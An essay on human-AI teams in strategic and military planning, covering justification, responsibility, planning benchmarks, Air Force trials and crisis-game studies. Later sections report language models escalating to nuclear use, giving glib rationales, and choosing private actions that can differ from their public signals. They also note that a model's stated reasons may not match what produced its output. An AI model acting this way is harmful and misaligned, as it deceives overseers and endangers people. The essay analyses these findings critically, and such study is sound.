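# Human-AI hybrid teams in strategic planning: who must justify a shared decision

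## What does it mean to justify a plan made with an AI?

Strategic planning means deciding how an organisation will reach a difficult goal with the people, money and time it has. Armed forces plan campaigns, ministries plan railways and emergency services plan for floods. In most of these organisations, the people who prepare a plan submit it to a decision-maker, the person or body with the authority to adopt or reject it, such as a commander, a minister or an elected council.

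AI systems have recently begun to take on parts of this work. Kase, Hung and colleagues wrote in *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022) that the US Army's planning process did not yet use guidance from AI. In June 2026, NATO issued a new edition of its planning doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations*, which lists the degree and focus of AI use among the matters for planners to consider.

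To justify a plan is to explain, to someone entitled to ask, why it is right or acceptable. A commander who doubts a staff officer's plan can ask for the officer's reasons and judge the officer by the answer. If an AI system replaces the officer or works alongside them, the commander can still ask, but it is less clear what the answer is worth and who else should give one. Much depends on which planning steps the system carried out.

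### The steps of planning

NATO divides planning into seven steps. Planning starts when a higher authority issues a directive. The commander and staff then frame the problem by identifying who the actors are, what they want, how they might respond and how much time is left. When levels of command plan one after another, a headquarters should use no more than a third of that time, so that the units below can plan too. Mission analysis comes next and establishes what the operation must achieve, within which limits and at what risk. The staff do most of the analysis, but the commander takes part and confirms the results.

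The staff then develop several courses of action, each a complete option for reaching the goal that states who does what, when and with which resources. Small teams draft these options and check that each is feasible, complete, able to accomplish the mission and different enough from the others to be a real alternative. They also judge whether each is acceptable, meaning that the likely gain is worth the expected casualties, expense and wider harm. Calculations of fuel and distance can't settle whether an option is acceptable. The commander sees the drafts early and can remove some or add others.

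In the fourth step, the staff examine the surviving courses of action and play them against an opponent in a wargame. In the fifth, they compare them using the commander's selection criteria and recommend one. The commander then decides, using both the recommendation and personal judgement, and may accept the recommended course, alter it, merge it with another or ask the staff for a new one. NATO says the commander "should explain the rationale for the decision, including the acceptance of risks". Finally, the staff turn the choice into a detailed plan and orders, which they keep revising as events unfold.

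This process produces both the staff's reasons for recommending a course of action and the commander's reasons for choosing it. The criteria are also the commander's. A person or a machine can use a scoring method to show which option does best on those criteria, but somebody still has to defend the criteria themselves.

Kase and colleagues describe the US Army's own seven-step process, which runs in much the same order. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a guide to planning for large-scale combat, reports that this remains the main process for division staffs. It also reports that these staffs struggle to understand which of their planning cells is responsible for what, so the division of labour was uncertain even before an AI was added.

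Civilian planning has close counterparts to most of these steps. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British finance ministry's guidance on judging public projects, officials begin with a rationale for acting (the framing of the problem), set objectives, and then appraise the options to find a preferred one. Delivery comes next, followed by monitoring, evaluation and feedback. Officials owe decision makers honest and impartial advice. Ministers make the decisions in central government; the previous edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2022)*, also named the appointed board members of arm's-length bodies and elected councillors as decision makers. Officials who advise a minister therefore have roughly the same role as a military staff advising its commander. The big difference is that a civilian project such as a railway has no enemy trying to defeat it, so most civilian planners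 have no step that corresponds to the wargame.

### What a wargame can show

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences. In the version NATO describes for planning staffs, each cycle consists of an action, a reaction and a counter-action. Specialists then assess what would probably have happened, a referee settles the conclusions, and scribes note what has to change. Ideally, the staff test each course of action against both the most likely and the most dangerous thing the adversary could do. The changes can include adding forces at some point, improving the casualty estimate, accounting for a risk nobody had listed, or identifying when the commander will have to make a decision.

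According to NATO, wargaming results "do not validate or invalidate" a course of action. This is partly because the staff have to assume what the adversary wants and can do, and the results of any mathematical models they use are only as good as the input figures.

In *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?* (2025), Ellison and Shepherd treat wargames as thought experiments, in which people use what they know to form a picture of the situation and act on it. They argue that winning does not make a decision valid, because decisions in conflict are often conjectures and dice partly determine the outcome of many games. Consistency does not make a decision valid either, since the same player may decide differently in an identical situation on another day. Observers also need more than the decision itself to learn why a player made it, because two players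 can make the same move from quite different understandings of the situation.

Ellison and Shepherd discuss human players but not games between AI systems, where the difficulty seems at least as great. Someone who watches an AI system choose a blockade over an air strike learns what it chose in that scenario under those rules, but little about its reasons. Inferring from any game what a real leader would do with lives at stake would also be rash, because players don't suffer the consequences of failure.

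A wargame is therefore of limited use in justifying a plan. Winning the wargame is a weak reason to adopt the plan. It is much better to be able to say that the wargame exposed a fuel shortage on the fourth day and that the team has dealt with it.

Emergency planners write about their exercises with more confidence. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101* advises communities to use exercises to test and validate their plans. The disagreement with NATO is probably smaller than the wording suggests. An exercise can establish that the sirens work and the buses arrive within the hour, because neither depends on an enemy's choice. It is harder to establish in advance whether frightened residents will board the buses.

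### Four ways to divide the work

A county that needs an evacuation plan for a river flood, for example, can bring an AI system into the planning in four ways, each with different duties to justify the plan.

- The AI plans alone. The system draws up the options, selects one and issues instructions, and no person shapes or approves the content. People still stand behind the system, because some institution has tested it, approved it for use and set the conditions of use. That institution is the authorising body.
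- The AI proposes and a person approves. The system produces a plan or a ranked list, and the county's emergency director adopts or rejects it.
- People and the AI build the plan together. Planners suggest routes, the system finds bottlenecks and offers alternatives, the planners change the goal in response, and by the end it may be hard to say who contributed what.
- People plan and the AI criticises. The planners write the plan themselves and the system looks for errors, missing cases and ways in which the plan could fail.

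Organisations can mix these arrangements within a single plan. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that different parties may have authority over gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The county could let a system forecast the water level on its own, work out the bus routes jointly with it and leave the evacuation order to the director. An outsider told only that "a human approved the plan" therefore doesn't know which parts the human approved or what the system had already settled.

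Approval can also be a formality. Mirsky and colleagues warn that passing a question up to a person achieves nothing if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it. When a director approves a forty-page plan after only four minutes to read it, the arrangement works much like one in which the AI plans alone.

### What researchers call a human-AI team

A hybrid team is a team of at least one person and one AI system whose contributions to the plan depend on each other. This definition covers many kinds of team, as does the research. For *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), Hughes and Habli collected 53 experimental papers, containing 54 studies, published before April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. They sorted the studies by features that psychologists use to describe human teams: how far the members depend on one another, whether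 they could swap roles, who leads and how information flows. Five types appeared in at least three studies each and together account for 42 of the 54 studies.

| Type | Studies | Members | How they work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | In turn, with different roles and one member in charge | The AI suggests what an image shows and the person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | All together, with different roles and shared leadership | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator photograph targets from the air |
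| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Back and forth, with different roles and one member in charge | Each controls part of the kitchen in a cooking game |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Back and forth, with the same role and shared leadership | Both try to score goals in a video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | All together, with the same role and shared leadership | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

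A planning staff is a group of specialists who work closely on one problem and give a recommendation to someone above them. None of the five types fully matches this. The AI Assistant type resembles the final handover, when an adviser recommends and someone else decides. Ad hoc dependency teams, which form for a single task, are closer to the work inside the staff, where people with different expertise have to combine their contributions. The forced dependency type somewhat resembles a single planner who develops a course of action with an AI system over several rounds. The two "equanimity" types, in which the human and the AI do the same job, are the least like a staff.

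Hughes and Habli found no studies of teams led by someone outside the team, which is roughly a minister's position and often a commander's. They also found only one study in which members with different roles all worked together under a single designated leader, and in that study one person taught five drones how to move.

The AI Assistant type also does not distinguish between two of the four arrangements. In one image-labelling study, the person saw the AI's suggestion before deciding. In a study of house prices, the person made an estimate first, then saw the AI's figure and adjusted the estimate. The second design is closer to the arrangement in which people plan and an AI criticises. People who have already committed to an answer have their own reasons to compare with the machine's, which people who start from the machine's answer may lack.

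Hughes and Habli conclude that findings about one type may not carry over to another. That warning seems right for planning, since most of the papers paired one person with one AI, and games were the most common field of application. Open-ended problems, the category that includes planning, were worked on by people in 29 studies and by AI systems in 23. The sorting deserves some caution because one of the two researchers did it alone, using categories made for human teams. The search also missed work that used other names, such as "human-autonomy teaming". These weaknesses could change the numbers in the table, but they are unlikely to change the main point that the same phrase covers very different relations between people and machines.

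### Explanation, justification and responsibility

Suppose the county lets the AI propose a plan and the emergency director approve it. The AI compares three evacuation plans and gives the top ranking to the one that sends the buses over an old bridge. The bridge's weight limit on file is out of date because a contractor copied it from an old survey. The director checks the number of buses and the timings and adopts the plan. The bridge gives way under the first bus, and several passengers are hurt.

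An explanation is an account of how or why a plan came about, while a justification gives people a reason to think the plan was acceptable. Here, the explanation might be that the system favoured short routes and the weight limit on file did not rule the bridge out. That can be true without giving the passengers any reason to think the plan was acceptable. To justify the plan, the director might tell them that the water was about to cut the longer road, with a care home still on the wrong side of it. This could be a good reason for using the bridge even if the system never considered the state of the longer road. So a plan can have a correct explanation and no justification, or a decent justification unrelated to how the plan arose. When NATO asks a commander to "explain the rationale" for a decision and the acceptance of risks, it is asking for a justification in this sense.

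Many AI systems give reasons along with their recommendations, but these reasons may differ from whatever produced the output. Mirsky and colleagues note that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation without faithfully identifying what the recommendation is based on. The director could still check a stated reason against the facts and, if it holds, adopt it as her own, but it would remain weak evidence of how the plan came about.

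The word "responsible" has several other meanings, which the bridge example helps distinguish. The contractor's copying, the system's ranking, the director's approval and the flood were all causally responsible, because each made a difference to the outcome. Blame requires fault. The contractor may have been careless, but the director may have done nothing wrong if no one could expect her to suspect the figure. Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences, usually by paying for them. In some legal systems, the county might have to compensate the passengers even if none of its officials was at fault.

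Answerability is the form of responsibility in which a person owes others her reasons, whether or not she is to blame. The director is answerable to the passengers for choosing the bridge. She may explain her choice fully and be blameless, but she cannot meet this duty by pointing to the contractor, because the contractor did not choose the route. Some philosophers argue that a harm caused with an AI system can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Even if they are right, someone may still owe the passengers an answer.

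Planning calls for answerability more than for the other forms, because answerability does not require an accident. The council may ask the director to defend the plan a week before the rain comes. If the bridge had held by luck, it would have been just as fair to ask why she trusted it.

### Who may ask for the reasons

The director's superiors, here the county council, will want to know whether the plan serves the aims they set and stays within the risks they accepted. They can usually see the whole analysis and send it back. Military planning works the same way. In NATO, each commander plans from the intent of the commander above, and choosing a course of action also produces a list of issues to raise at that higher level.

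The bus drivers have a different claim to a justification because they bear the risk of a plan they did not write. They need to know what to do and why the danger is worth it. NATO asks the staff to describe the chosen course of action in simple language that nobody can misunderstand, and has the commander seek advice from subordinate commanders before deciding. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for staffs, reminds planners that a soldier ultimately has to carry out the mission. Knowing that a system scored this option highest does little to help that soldier.

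The people affected by a plan may also want it justified to them. An evacuation that saves the most lives overall may leave one street until last, and its residents can reasonably ask why. They may reject the criteria even if the county applied them correctly. People rank values differently, and Mirsky and colleagues observe that combining their positions into a single recommendation can conceal whose priorities prevailed. An AI system that returns one best plan is prone to this problem. In war, those affected include civilians on the other side. NATO's test of acceptability requires the staff to weigh collateral effects and the impact on society, but staff can weigh people's interests without justifying the plan to them.

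Courts usually get involved later and ask narrower questions. They consider whether the director had the power to make the decision, whether she followed the required procedure, and whether the result was lawful. They rely heavily on what the county wrote down at the time. A plan can pass all these tests and still be poor, so a defence that satisfies a judge may not satisfy the drivers and the residents.

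The public pays for government plans and elects many of the people who adopt them. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* accepted that people should be able to see the rationale behind government decisions. *Publishing business cases guidance for departments*, the British guidance on how to do this, says a business case includes the objectives, the complete shortlist of options with their costs, benefits and risks, and the rationale for the preferred choice. The shortlist lets readers see what the government turned down. If an AI system drew up the shortlist, readers would also need to know which options it left off and why.

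This practice does not carry over easily to the armed forces. A commander who publishes the courses of action before an operation also shows them to the enemy. The public may therefore have to wait until the operation is over to learn the reasons, or rely on a committee or an inspector who can hear them in secret.

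## How do plans by AI systems compare with plans by people and by hybrid teams?

Anyone who may ask for the reasons behind a plan may also ask why an AI system was involved. One answer is that the system plans better than people do, or almost as well and much faster. Most direct tests of this claim come from armed forces and intelligence services, so a county planning for floods has to apply their results with some care.

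The armed forces already use such systems. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. The system continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders within seconds, but people still select the targets.

### From an order and a map to a recommendation

Armed forces publish little about how their planning software works, so *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design based on public doctrine. The design follows the usual planning steps.

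A language model first reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the assigned task, the purpose, the constraints and any implied tasks. An order to secure a hill, for instance, may imply securing the road to it. Other software splits a digital map into layers such as roads, rivers and high ground, and adds the weather.

The system then has to locate the enemy. It starts from a template of how the enemy's doctrine arranges units and fits it to the real terrain, for example by placing artillery behind a ridge. It corrects these positions using surveillance reports and uses a generative model to estimate where the unseen units are. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

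In the worked example, a battalion has to take a hill and a road. The ridges across its path favour the defenders, while the road along it helps the attackers move. The system combines these facts with the battalion's own forces and the estimated enemy positions (two companies and a platoon in front, an understrength company behind) to produce several courses of action. It simulates each one against the enemy's most likely course of action, estimates the chance of success and the losses, and recommends the best. The commander sees how the system derived each result and makes the final decision.

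Park and colleagues have not yet tested this design, and mistakes could enter at several points. If the model draws a dashed unit on the wrong side of a ridge, every simulation will repeat the mistake, and the final scores will look just as precise. Testing a plan against only the most likely enemy move is also weaker than NATO's test, which ideally includes the most dangerous move too. If the software ranks options by success and losses, its designers have chosen criteria that NATO leaves to the commander.

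Dividing the work among several AI agents and checking the result seems to help. The system of this kind in *IFPV* (2026) raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7% compared with a language model that wrote its plan in a single step. This comparison included no human planners, so it doesn't show whether the system plans better than people do.

### Complete problems and incomplete ones

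How well a language model plans depends heavily on how much of the problem someone has already written down. A formal planning task completely describes the starting situation, the goal, and what every available action requires and changes, so a program can check whether a plan works. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave 360 new tasks of this kind to language models and specialised planning programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, solved 245, and the best specialised program solved 234. When the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the task descriptions with meaningless ones, the model did worse but remained competitive with the best programs.

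*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, in which a military staff starts with many documents, some of which disagree. The test used ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve deliberately incomplete documents. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good analysis, and another language model graded the answers against them. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements.

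The models met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several documents and 33% when they had to infer it. They were good at listing the limits on an operation (72%) but much worse at naming the information a commander would still need (31%) and the points at which the commander would have to make a decision (38%).

About six in ten failures were omissions. In a scenario about protecting civilians in Cuba, one model's brief listed the regime's weaknesses and elsewhere called for publishing evidence of killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the point of the operation. A commander who checked every sentence of that brief might find nothing wrong, because the fault was in what it left out. This makes it harder to justify an AI's plan by saying that someone checked it.

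No human planners wrote briefs, so the 62% cannot be compared with a human score. Human planners also agreed only moderately on whether a brief met a requirement (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software, although the mixed results do little to promote it. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, including all of the model's briefs for one crisis, so a staff that relied on this model would need another way to plan.

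### Speed and viability in the Air Force tests

The best-known comparisons with people come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in which software teams build planning tools and military operators try them. In DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team built tools for matching weapons to targets. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that staff using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. These figures make the AI roughly 400 times faster per course of action.

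Some of the AI's options would not have worked. For example, Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters these figures, said a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky was cloudy (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Breaking Defense pointed out that catching a subtle error like this takes more expertise than catching a blatant one.

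The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, since people make mistakes too. The official account adds that one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. It also says that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A person who spent one minute checking each of the 6,000 would need 100 hours, so in practice the software also has to select the few that a person sees.

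DASH-3, in September 2025, required fuller courses of action, including the refuelling, reconnaissance and other support that a strike needs. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports for the Air Force that operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom typically took around 19 minutes, and that 48% of their options counted as viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

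This compares the best of several tools with ordinary human performance. Henley doesn't give scores for the other tools or say how many options the evaluators judged. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under time pressure and given them problems outside their normal training. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The operators also had to work without their usual classified networks and absorb about 20 pages of new material, much of which they forgot or misremembered under pressure.

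The company with the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages to prepare them for its software. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model.

The DASH-3 simulation also could not fully include weather, which had caused the infrared mistake in DASH-2, so people added it by hand as closed airfields and delays. The 97% is therefore poor evidence that the tools had learned to account for cloud cover.

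The importance of the gap between the best tool's 97% and the human planners' 48% also depends on whether the commander can tell good options from bad. If each option independently has the reported chance of being viable, ten options from the tool would include at least one unworkable option about 26% of the time, and three from the human planners would include at least one workable option about 86% of the time. A commander who can tell them apart would therefore lose less by relying on the human staff than the gap suggests, while one who can't would be much safer with the tool. The real chances will differ, because options from one source tend to share the same mistakes.

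Richards and Arrington explain "viable" as meaning that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the available forces. In NATO's terms, this is closer to feasibility than to acceptability. The problems in DASH-3 were tactical, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. A viable airstrike can still be foolish, for instance because it widens a war, and DASH-3 did not measure whether plans were foolish in this sense. A civilian equivalent would have the same limit, since it could show that an AI's evacuation timetable works without showing that the county is right to evacuate.

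Later experiments have not filled these gaps. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that in 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the first three sprints, and that one captain said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take, but he gives no viability figures. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports Ohlund as saying that the programme is now moving towards ambiguous problems that have "no perfect answer". Those would resemble strategic planning more closely, though they will also be harder to score.

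### A small hybrid staff against a large human one

Two trials at the US Army's Command and General Staff College were closer to ordinary staff work. In one, 14 students carried out a mission analysis with minimal help from AI, while two students did the same job with AI agents they had built on a commercial platform. The larger group took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, or roughly four person-hours, with one hour spent setting up the agents and one generating the products.

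*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the pair's briefing was 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. The agents could describe a map but not draw one. The pair's problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the larger group's, but some risk assessments were missing because the students' instructions to the agents had gaps. This omission is serious because a commander is supposed to use the briefing to decide which risks to accept. It resembles the omissions in MA-Bench.

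The 60% score measures how similar the AI-assisted briefing was to the human one, and only loosely how good either was. An exact match counted as 100%, so the AI-assisted briefing lost marks wherever it differed, even if the difference was an improvement. An instructor and a student at the college wrote the account, which describes a single trial and doesn't mention outside judges. The time saved is still large enough to take seriously.

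In the other trial, students planned the operation and an AI system judged the outcomes in a wargame. On the third turn, a friendly battalion with three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The system ruled that the friendly force kept 75% of its strength and the enemy 40%. The staff thought this was far too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, the system cited the full air and artillery support assigned to the attack. The staff had assumed, without noticing, that this support would have little effect. They ran the turn again with weak support, and the friendly force kept 55% of its strength.

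The rerun showed that the system responded sensibly to a changed input. It did not show that 75% was a good prediction, so Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) goes too far in treating the result as proof that the system's logic was sound. More usefully, the disagreement exposed an assumption that the staff could then defend or drop.

The same trial also showed how easily the people writing the instructions can bias the outcome. When they described every friendly action in detail, the system repeatedly favoured the friendly side. With a shorter description of the main effort and key tasks, the staff found its judgements more realistic. An officer who defends a plan because it did well in such a game should be able to say how the staff described the plan to the system.

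### When the team follows the machine

A hybrid team can also do worse because of its AI. At the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, staff officers played a game about the Army's Pacific command. One team could use Donovan, a planning system from Scale AI that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The system's first recommendation didn't account for limits on the team's resources, but it looked sound, and the team adopted it as a starting point.

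About thirty minutes into the game, the players realised they lacked the resources for the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that one team member still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost the game.

Wilcox and Metcalf see two effects here, anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring keeps later thinking close to a first suggestion, even a bad one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The player's remark may explain why the player trusted the plan, but it could not justify the plan, because by then the team knew about the shortage the machine had missed.

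In a crisis exercise on 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their proposals left out Taiwan, and the AI system Donovan did not prompt them to consider it. The lead facilitator noticed the omission. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned the island. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by its nature, reason about the unprecedented. One omission by one model released in 2024 is far too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the students missed Taiwan too.

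Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games anecdotal. They report no comparison with a team that had no AI, and people also cling to a colleague's bad plan. Still, the case of the missing resources is worrying because the mistake was ordinary, and the players could understand it and eventually found it. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before consulting the AI, and to stop using it when they no longer understand the plan, since a person will have to brief the plan and be responsible for the consequences. Thinking first may not be enough, because the organisers had discouraged the team in the missing-resources case from using the system at the outset, and the team still anchored on the first answer.

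### What the other games add

In Frontlines of Rasputitsa, an experiment on 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre compared an AI playing by itself with an AI and people playing together. When the AI ran a complete wargame by itself, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors, according to *From Strategy to Code* (2025). In the first cooperative game, it was good at explaining the rules but poor at applying them accurately. After the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format, the AI followed them significantly better.

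The centre published no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Broken rules within a good story still matter for justification, because a reader who judges a plan by whether its story is coherent would miss these errors. The result also fits the staff college's finding, although the AI did better with more structure in one trial and with less detail in the other. It seems to have needed precise rules but did not benefit from a long list of its own side's intentions.

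Snow Globe is a wargaming system built by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. In April 2025, six people used it to plan a response to a fictional international crisis. Each had an AI assistant and chose its outlook from a list that included "Pacifist", "Aggressor" and "Strategist". *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, reports an average rating of 4.25 out of 5. Three-quarters of survey respondents said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Probably only four people responded, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

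The players enjoyed the game and got new ideas, but nobody measured the quality of their plans, and no group played without assistants. All the respondents thought their assistant "seemed accurate", but in the chat logs only one of the six players, the one with the most experience of writing prompts, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. The other five could hardly have passed these on to a superior. A player who chose the "Aggressor" assistant partly chose what advice to receive, and would need to mention that when defending an aggressive plan.

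How an organisation connects people and AI may matter as much as which AI it buys. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, examines three designs for a military staff that uses AI agents. The researchers applied each design to three possible Chinese attacks on Taiwan: a blockade, missile strikes and an invasion. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, the lead researcher says the best design in each case was the "Adaptive Staff Model", in which people and AI agents keep revising the plan in response to each other. The researcher gives no scores there and mentions tests with several AI models but none with a working human staff. The result is therefore a reason to try the design in a real headquarters, and Richards and Arrington propose a similar pilot.

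### When a hybrid team beats its best member

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. It also did worse on decisions than on creative work, although few of the experiments involved creative work.

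These experiments predate today's models, so their averages describe older systems. But a likely reason for the pattern still applies. To improve on a stronger partner, the weaker one has to know when the partner is wrong, and someone who is worse at the task will often misjudge that. For example, a director who changes a good evacuation plan on instinct may make it worse.

The newer planning tests don't show when a hybrid team beats its best member, because none of the published results includes scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same problem. The results do suggest that people are better at some parts of the work and AI at others. The best DASH-3 tool recalled every figure in the briefing, unlike the people, while the staff college students could draw the maps that their agents couldn't. A team could beat both members by giving each part of the work to whichever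 does it better, without either overruling the other.

In the staff college wargame, the staff already had a view of the battle when the AI contradicted them, and they could ask about its reasoning, change an input and try again. At the War College, by contrast, the AI's answer became the team's own starting point. These are only two cases, but they support having people plan and the AI criticise, at least where people know enough to argue back.

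### What a track record adds to a justification

Results like these matter to a decision-maker mainly as a track record of how often a system has been right. Suppose the county has run 50 evacuation drills, and the AI's predicted travel times were within ten minutes of the real ones in 48 of them. When the bus drivers ask the emergency director why she trusts the timetable, she can cite this record. It is a better answer than any fluent explanation from the system, because the drills checked the system's estimates against real buses.

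The answer covers only what the drills tested. It does not address residents who object that their street comes last, because they are not disputing the travel times. The drill record also applies only to the version of the system and the data used in the drills. The best DASH-3 tool reached 97% on material that its makers had cleaned up, so the director cannot claim a similar figure for a system that reads old weight limits from a contractor's file. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, some of the drills need repeating.

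A record is harder to build for larger plans. Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, studied AI support for planning whole military operations on behalf of the UK's defence laboratory. They argue that such plans are better or worse rather than correct or incorrect, and that people can tell which only in retrospect. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and they would rather ask whether the AI helps planners reach sound and compelling plans. Even hindsight is limited, because nobody finds out how a rejected plan, such as an alternative railway route, would have turned out.

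A track record gives the most support to the parts of a plan that repeat and that someone can check, such as fuel, timings and loads. It gives the least support to the choice of goals and the acceptance of risks, where the people entitled to a justification usually want reasons specific to the case. Whether reliability alone could ever be enough depends on what a person must know before adopting a plan. A good record can also do some harm if it leads people to stop checking.

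A commander can also have a duty to justify ignoring a tool. For example, if a tool had proved clearly better than the staff at working out fuel and timings under realistic conditions, a commander who ignored it and ran out of fuel would have to explain why. The DASH results are not yet strong enough to create that duty, because they come from short experiments with tools that the experiments' own sponsor did not consider ready for use.

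## What do language models do when they decide alone in a crisis game, and do their stated reasons explain it?

Researchers have tested sole-AI planning, in which no person shapes or approves the plan, mostly in crisis games. A language model plays a country's government or a team of its advisers. The prompt describes the situation, the country's aims and the available moves. The model writes out its reasoning and picks its moves. In longer games, it then gets an account of what happened and plays the next turn.

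The written reasoning resembles what a commander would ask of a staff officer. If it were sound and showed how the model reached its choice, even a plan made without people would come with reasons. Because the games are about war, a county can't use them to judge whether a model would evacuate the right streets. But they do show how much a model's choices can depend on things that nobody could offer as a reason, which matters to the county too.

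### Two experiments from 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran simulations in which one model played all eight countries. Each game lasted 14 turns, and the 27 possible actions ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Before acting, the model had to write up to 250 words of private reasoning. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations, with ten games for each combination.

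All five models escalated to some degree, even when no country had attacked another at the start. In some games, the researchers' escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn. Four of the models had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Of these, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most roughly 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, used them in about 7%.

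The stated reasons varied in quality. GPT-4-Base once explained a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, gave a bad argument, but one that people could at least dispute. It wrote that a rival's new nuclear weapons threatened Red's security and that a full nuclear attack would remove the threat and establish Red's dominance in the region.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American carrier group confronts many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team chooses among 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models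 were not closer to the experts.

In these simulations, a single model wrote the whole team's discussion before choosing. Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated players hardly engaged with each other and kept up a "farcical harmony". Giving the players extreme characters, such as pacifist or aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the choices. A real staff argues about a plan partly so that someone will find its flaws. A transcript in which everyone agrees is poor evidence that anyone tested the plan, though it may look like a record of such an argument.

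All these models are now obsolete, so their rates of escalation are mainly of historical interest.

### Private reasoning, public signal and action

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers against each other. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move, then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match the signal.

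The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of them, but Payne assigned each a number for the analysis. The first use of tactical nuclear weapons was 450, and all-out war was 1,000. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

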